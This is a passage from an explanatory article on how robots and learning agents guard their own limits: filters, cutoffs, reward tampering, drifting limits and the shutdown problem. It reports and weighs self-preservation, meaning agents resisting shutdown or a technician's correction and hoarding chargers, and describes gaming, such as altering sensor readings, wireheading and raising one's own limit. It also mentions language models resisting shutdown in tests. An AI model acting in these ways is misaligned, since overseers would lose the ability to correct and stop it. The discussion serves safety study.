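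According to Sha, the guarantee depends on three conditions. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work despite the faults the designers have allowed for. Each use also needs its own switching rule, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). If the rule triggers the switch too late, the simple controller can't save the robot.

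If the rule is too cautious, the learned controller rarely runs. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to let it run more often on mobile robots. As conditions change, their system recalculates the region from which its simple controllers can recover, and it can switch between several of these controllers. The system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults.

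A cutoff needs a working sensor, a working switch and the right threshold, but no model of recovery. It guarantees only that the power goes off, which doesn't always make a robot safe.

### Combining the layers

A robot can use several of these methods because they work at different times. Penalties and constraints shape the policy during training, while filters, switches and cutoffs act while the policy runs. For example, Ségas and colleagues' Go2 learned from a penalty to stay well below its factory cutoff, but the cutoff remained in case the penalty wasn't enough on a hot day or with a blocked leg.

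Layers can also work against each other. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) tested this on a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to copy a reaching movement through a space occupied by a basketball. A safety filter corrected the robot's commands 50 times a second to keep it away from the ball, and an operator could trigger an emergency stop.

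One policy was trained without the filter. When the two were combined, the policy kept reaching forward while the filter pushed it back. The conflict resembled the one between Speedy's two rules, but the robot thrashed about instead of circling. The researchers trained a second policy with the filter. They gave it information about the nearest obstacle and the filter's recent corrections, and penalised it for commands that needed correcting. The table shows the results of ten trials with each policy.

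| | Trained without the filter | Trained with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time in violation of the limit | 46.9% | 8.1% |
| Average position error | 9.4 cm | 7.6 cm |
| Trials needing an emergency stop | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The benefit was smaller when Mohnot and colleagues repeated the test with another pretrained policy. The share of time in violation fell from 7.6% to 5.2%, but the average position error rose from 5.5 to 12.2 cm, and neither version needed an emergency stop. Even with the filter, the best policies sometimes broke the limit. The researchers don't claim a complete guarantee, because delays between commands, errors in the model and conflicts between constraints can all cause violations.

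The limit in this experiment was a distance. A filter for motor heat would usually have more time to act, but suddenly reducing the torque in a leg could upset a robot's balance in the same way. Training with the filter would let the policy learn to shift the robot's weight first.

A filter can also interfere with learning. In Kushwaha and Biron's cart tasks, the filter turned many different commands into the same safe one, so the agent couldn't tell which were better. In four of ten training runs, the agent learned nothing. A small penalty for each correction solved the problem, because it gave the agent a reason to choose commands that the filter wouldn't change.

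### Learned constraints and cutoffs compared

Showing that a learned policy is safe is much harder than showing that a cutoff works. Kushwaha and Biron tested finished policies in up to 300 new simulated episodes for each setting of the filter's margin. If no more than eight of the 300 were unsafe, they could say with 95% confidence that the true rate of unsafe episodes was at most 5%. Of 120 policies trained without a filter, 78 passed on their own and 114 passed with one added. But the filter made some machines much slower. On two simulated running tasks, it reduced the average score of policies trained without any safety term from 7,267 to 543.

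Such a result applies only to the policy and conditions tested, and any further training makes it out of date. It is also far weaker than what safety standards require of a cutoff. A protective stop on an industrial robot must normally have less than a one-in-a-million chance per hour of failing dangerously. By the rule of three, showing this through trials alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or roughly 340 years. Manufacturers can instead calculate this chance from the failure rates of the parts, because a cutoff has few parts and its behaviour doesn't change with training.

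| | Learned constraint | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity | Can change how the machine moves to suit the load, ground and temperature | Same threshold and response every time |
| Guarantee | None for a single run; at best a measured failure rate under the tested conditions | Power goes off at the threshold if the sensor and switch work |
| Verification | Many trials, repeated after any retraining | Tests and calculations that don't involve the policy |
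| Typical failure | Crosses the limit when the task pays enough or conditions differ from training | Stops the machine at a dangerous moment, or acts at the wrong threshold |

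## What goes wrong when an agent guards its own limits?

An agent can score well at guarding its limits without protecting its hardware. It may alter the sensor reading instead of controlling the temperature, follow a limit that no longer suits its worn parts, or loosen the limit. An agent that does protect itself well may have a reason to gather more resources than it needs or to stop people from switching it off.

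### Changing the reading

Suppose a robot loses points when the thermometer on a motor's housing shows a high temperature. In the motors that Kawaharazuka and colleagues studied, a strong pull heats the core about 14 °C above the housing within seconds, while the housing takes minutes to warm up. Training could therefore teach the robot to work in short, hard bursts, which hardly change the thermometer reading even though they repeatedly heat the core.

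A policy can also exploit other inputs to the reward, which is why Ségas and colleagues used the commanded walking speed in their heat calculation. In their model, a front thigh motor loses about 11% more heat to the air per degree of temperature difference at 1.5 metres per second than at 1, so using the measured speed would have rewarded the robot for walking too fast. The commanded speed is less accurate when the robot gets stuck, because the calculation still includes the extra cooling from walking. But the policy can't change the command, so it can't use that error to raise its reward.

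Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a simpler example, a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing. Omohundro's solution is to define the goal as winning games in the world. It is harder to define a goal in terms of a motor winding's actual temperature, because the robot knows that temperature only through sensors and models.

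Chase Metoyer tested this kind of tampering in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. The agents earned a reward when one of their three needs fell, and some also had an action that reset all three to zero. Metoyer calls using this action wireheading and distinguishes it from farming, in which an agent meets a need through a pointless event in the world, such as dropping a key and picking it up again.

The agent should not have gained by giving up the task to reset its needs. The total reward from the needs can't exceed the starting drive, which is 0.75 because each need starts at 0.5 and the drive is the sum of their squares. In the task with a key and a locked door, the best solutions used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal, earning a total reward of at least 1.46 on each of 200 layouts.

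Even so, only 2 of 80 agents with the reset learned to solve this task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents that failed kept their needs low and earned only about 0.7. In a second task, none of the 20 agents with the reset succeeded, while all 20 without it did.

The agents' choices stayed close to random, and some used the reset less often than chance, so they did not clearly learn to tamper. Metoyer suggests, though the experiments did not test this, that an agent acting almost at random resets its needs often enough to collect nearly all of the available 0.75. The frequent small rewards from resets may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

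Charging the agent for each reset solved the problem, as the table shows for one version of the first task.

| Reward and reset | Agents that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task and needs, no reset | 20 of 20 |
| Task and needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| Task and needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Task and needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| Task and needs, reset costs 1 | 20 of 20 |

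The results come from one learning algorithm and two small grid worlds. They suggest that a designer should check what a robot can do to its own sensors, even if tampering would be a poor strategy in theory. If a robot could recalibrate its thermometer, for instance, the designer could penalize recalibration or allow only a technician to do it.

### When the hardware ages

Even untampered sensor readings can become misleading as a machine ages. A thermometer that drifts by 1 °C a year may read 80 °C after five years when the motor is at 85 °C. The motor's ageing insulation may also tolerate less heat by then. If the software limit were still 80 °C, both changes would reduce the safety margin.

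Motor wear can also make a learned policy unsuitable while the limit remains correct. Torque depends on current and magnet strength, so if the magnets lose 5% of their strength, the motor needs about 5% more current for the same torque, and the winding produces about 11% more heat. A policy without temperature readings, like the one on the Go2, would keep the same gait, and the motor would run hotter.

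In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose ways to build such wear into a simulation, but they report no experiment. Sensors could drift out of calibration or lose precision as damage accumulates, motors could weaken, and joints could stop working. The interoceptive AI group also hopes that a robot with a damaged part will learn to put less stress on it. According to AlphaGalileo, the group still plans to study how damage affects an agent's attention and planning.

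### Who may move the limit?

A limit that no longer fits the hardware has to change, and only the robot is always there to change it. But the evidence it collects favours raising the limit, because the benefit appears as soon as the robot finishes a job it would otherwise have interrupted, while the harm may take years to appear.

Suppose a robot raises its motor's temperature limit by 1 °C whenever the limit interrupts a job and nothing has broken so far. The limit starts at 80 °C, and the motor burns out at 120 °C. The robot can raise the limit 39 times without damage, but the fortieth increase allows the motor to get hot enough to burn out.

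*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) shows how a number that a neural network adjusts for itself can drift in one direction. The network, an image classifier, controlled its own learning rate, which determines how much it changes after each example. If the network accepted a handwritten digit, a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the rate and one from 5 to 9 raised it. Before accepting a digit, the network compared how well it would classify recent images with the old rate and with the new one. It could still harm itself by misreading a digit.

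The researchers then alternated calm periods with stormy ones, in which they repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits. The network quickly raised its learning rate in the stormy periods, which helped it relearn the labels, but it hardly lowered the rate when calm returned. Man and colleagues think the persistently high rate may explain the network's relatively poor accuracy in later calm periods. In a comparison network, the learning rate changed at random but drifted upward because it could not fall below a minimum. A robot's limit could drift upward in the same way if it had a minimum but no maximum, even if the robot gained nothing from a higher limit.

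This is only indirect evidence, because a learning rate is not a safety limit. With a temperature limit, the reward can also cause upward drift. If the robot loses points for exceeding the current limit, it can avoid the penalty by raising the limit instead of cooling the motor.

Omohundro expects advanced agents to protect their goals from change, because an agent with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. Such an agent would leave its temperature limit alone, but it might also resist a technician who wanted to lower the limit on an ageing motor.

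One compromise is to let the robot lower its limit but not raise it, as Intel does with computer makers. False alarms would gradually make such a robot too cautious, so a person would need to be able to inspect the hardware and restore the limit.

### The case for a stake in survival

Some researchers want machines to do more than follow limits. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019), two neuroscientists argue that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, as living things do, because designers can't foresee every situation it will meet.

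Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains Man and Damasio's reasoning. People keep an ordinary robot charged, connected and at a comfortable temperature, so it has no need to look after itself. The two researchers would make it vulnerable, for example by building it from soft materials full of sensors that could detect a cut. Neural networks would connect what happens outside the robot with changes inside it. A robot concerned with its own survival might then find solutions that nobody had programmed, and its basic values would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed".

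Man and Damasio also expect such machines to have an equivalent of feelings. Their article is a proposal for a new class of machines, so it does not test that claim.

The image classifier experiment tested a more modest claim, that vulnerability can make a learner more adaptable. With stable labels, the vulnerable network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate. When the researchers swapped two labels about once every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept improving. Man and colleagues did not compare it with standard methods for adjusting the learning rate, so vulnerability may not be the best way to get this benefit. They also defined success in advance as classifying recent images correctly, so the network did not learn that value itself.

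### Does looking after oneself lead to caring for others?

Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Damasio, argue that machines exposed to permanent harm could become more careful and more considerate. In most simulations, an agent that dies starts again, and some agents in EVAAA learned to take advantage of this. A mortal agent can't start again, so to survive for long it should avoid actions it can't undo and keep as many options open as possible.

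Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent's influence over its possible futures "empowerment". A broken robot has none, because nothing it does makes a difference. Other agents can increase a robot's empowerment by repairing it, sharing information or bringing it supplies, so over a long enough period the robot may gain by keeping them in good condition too. The researchers think it might eventually treat reliable partners almost as part of itself.

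By this argument, the robot has less reason to care about someone who can't help it. In the main experiment that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite, care also did not develop from self-regulation alone. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man simulated two agents, only one of which had access to food. At every step, that agent could eat or pass food to its partner. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and without food it had a 10% chance of dropping from high to low.

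An agent's drive was about 3.0 when its energy was low and about 0.05 when its energy was high. If the owner of the food ate it, the owner's energy was certain to stay high. If the owner passed the food, it ran a 10% risk of low energy, an average loss of about 0.29. An owner that regulated only its own energy therefore had no reason to share, and in the simulation it rarely did, whether or not it could see its partner's energy.

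The owner learned to share when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the owner's. Feeding a hungry partner then reduced the owner's drive by about 1.47, much more than the 0.29 it risked. Owners that could also see the partner's energy were more selective, passing food when the partner needed it most.

In another version, both agents could move around and collect food. Each occasionally had an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it, so each had a practical reason to keep its partner alive. They still learned to help only when their drives were linked. With a discount factor of 0.99, though, they looked only about 100 steps ahead, while each agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps. The experiment does not rule out that agents that looked much further ahead would learn to help for their own benefit.

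Man and Damasio had already made empathy a condition for safety. Science News reports that they suggested two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". The experiment supports including the second rule, but designers would have to build it in and decide whose needs count, and by how much.

### Can a satisfied agent rest?

Another argument for homeostatic goals is that an agent can complete them. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas, one of the researchers behind BioBlue, compares a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible with one that aims for 100 and can stop when it has them.

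Pihlakas would give an agent several such goals and penalise the square of each deviation. Eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink, and squaring has a similar effect because the largest deviation adds the most to the total penalty. With two equally important needs, deviations of 0 and 10 give a penalty of 100, while deviations of 5 and 5 give 50. The agent therefore has a reason to attend to its most neglected need instead of pushing one goal to an extreme.

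Once all its needs are met, the agent can stay idle. Pihlakas also expects it to accept new set points more readily than a maximiser would, because it doesn't have to plan indefinitely for its present ones. Pihlakas argues for these claims without testing them in experiments, and lists the acceptance of changing targets among the problems that still need work.

Experiments show that a bounded goal doesn't guarantee restrained behaviour. In BioBlue, language models sometimes pushed a quantity far above its target, even though the penalty was much larger than the gain. Metoyer's agents gave up a task that would have earned them more. These are failures of learning, and they don't refute the claim that an agent that pursued its bounded goals correctly would have less reason to go to extremes.

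### Why survival can be worth protecting

The main argument against giving machines a stake in their own condition applies even if they learn perfectly. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. A chess robot, for example, would try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It might also take over other computers to play better.

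A bounded goal can produce the same incentive if it has to hold for a long time. Suppose a robot must keep its battery charged for 50 years and depends on one charger, with a 1% chance each year of losing it permanently. The robot has about a 61% chance of success. If taking control of a second charger lowers the yearly risk to 0.1%, its chance rises to about 95%. A third charger would help a little more. The robot can keep making failure less likely even though its charge level has an upper bound.

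Pihlakas acknowledges part of this problem. Needs return after the agent has met them, and aims such as saving money or guarding against future risks may have no natural end. Pihlakas suggests giving these aims diminishing returns, so that each further precaution is worth less than the last.

A self-regulating robot's incentive to avoid shutdown also depends on how the designer calculates the reward. Suppose the robot earns one point for every step on which its motor is within limits, and nothing when it is off. With a discount factor of 0.99, it could lose up to 100 points by shutting down. If it instead only loses points for deviations, a cool and fully charged robot scores at most zero, the same as when it is off, so it gains nothing by staying on. Adding a reward for work would again give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

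*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives a mathematical version of the argument. An agent that shuts down stays in that state and gives up every other option. If an agent can choose between shutdown and three other final states, and a designer assigns their rewards at random, shutdown will be the best choice only one time in four. The paper proves that, in many environments with this kind of structure, the best policies for most reward functions avoid shutdown.

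The theorem concerns ideal policies for a broad range of possible rewards, and real designers don't choose rewards at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that the next step, from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others, was only a conjecture. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that it may predict little, because people often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, but a walking robot has little chance of that.

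The time horizon also matters, because a policy that looks two seconds ahead gains nothing by securing a charger for next year. The concern applies to agents that can make long plans and affect whether people can stop them. Christov-Moore and colleagues, who favour mortal machines, accept that such an agent might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, but they do not compare the two experimentally.

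### Putting instructions first

One reply is to rank human instructions above self-protection, as Asimov's laws do. A robot that follows this ranking will switch itself off when told to, however much it would gain by staying on. But the ranking does less to limit what the robot may do before anyone gives an instruction. If nobody has forbidden it to take a second charger, it could still take one to protect itself.

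Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent can have several goals, including respect for human preferences. Survival may help with one goal and conflict with another, so the agent will not necessarily put survival first. In some tests, language models have resisted shutdown, although clearer instructions reduced this in most cases.

Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. The agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, and will try to cause the press if it prefers to be off. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results and not about whether it interfered with the button.

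A designer could try to build an agent that does care about interfering. Thorstad illustrates another way to think about obedience with a dog that would rather eat something unpleasant it found on a walk, but drops it when asked. An agent's preferences may likewise change once someone makes a request. Thorstad warns, however, that existing technical methods for making agents accept shutdown can considerably reduce their performance.

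Another reply is to treat self-maintenance only as a means to the assigned task, as when a planetary rover pauses to cool down so it can finish its mission. The robot then has no reason to preserve itself after the mission. But Omohundro's argument still applies during the mission, because his chess robot also protects itself only to play chess. A designer would still need to give an order to stop priority over the mission.

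An agent may also learn to pursue a step towards a goal for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which a person's final goal is for the agent to shut down. If the agent earns rewards for steps towards shutdown, it may stay on to keep collecting them. A rover that earned points each time it cooled its motors could heat them again to earn more. Rewarding only the finished mission would remove that incentive but make learning harder. In Metoyer's first task, 11 of 20 agents succeeded when rewarded only for the task, compared with all 20 agents that were also rewarded for meeting their needs and could not reset those needs.
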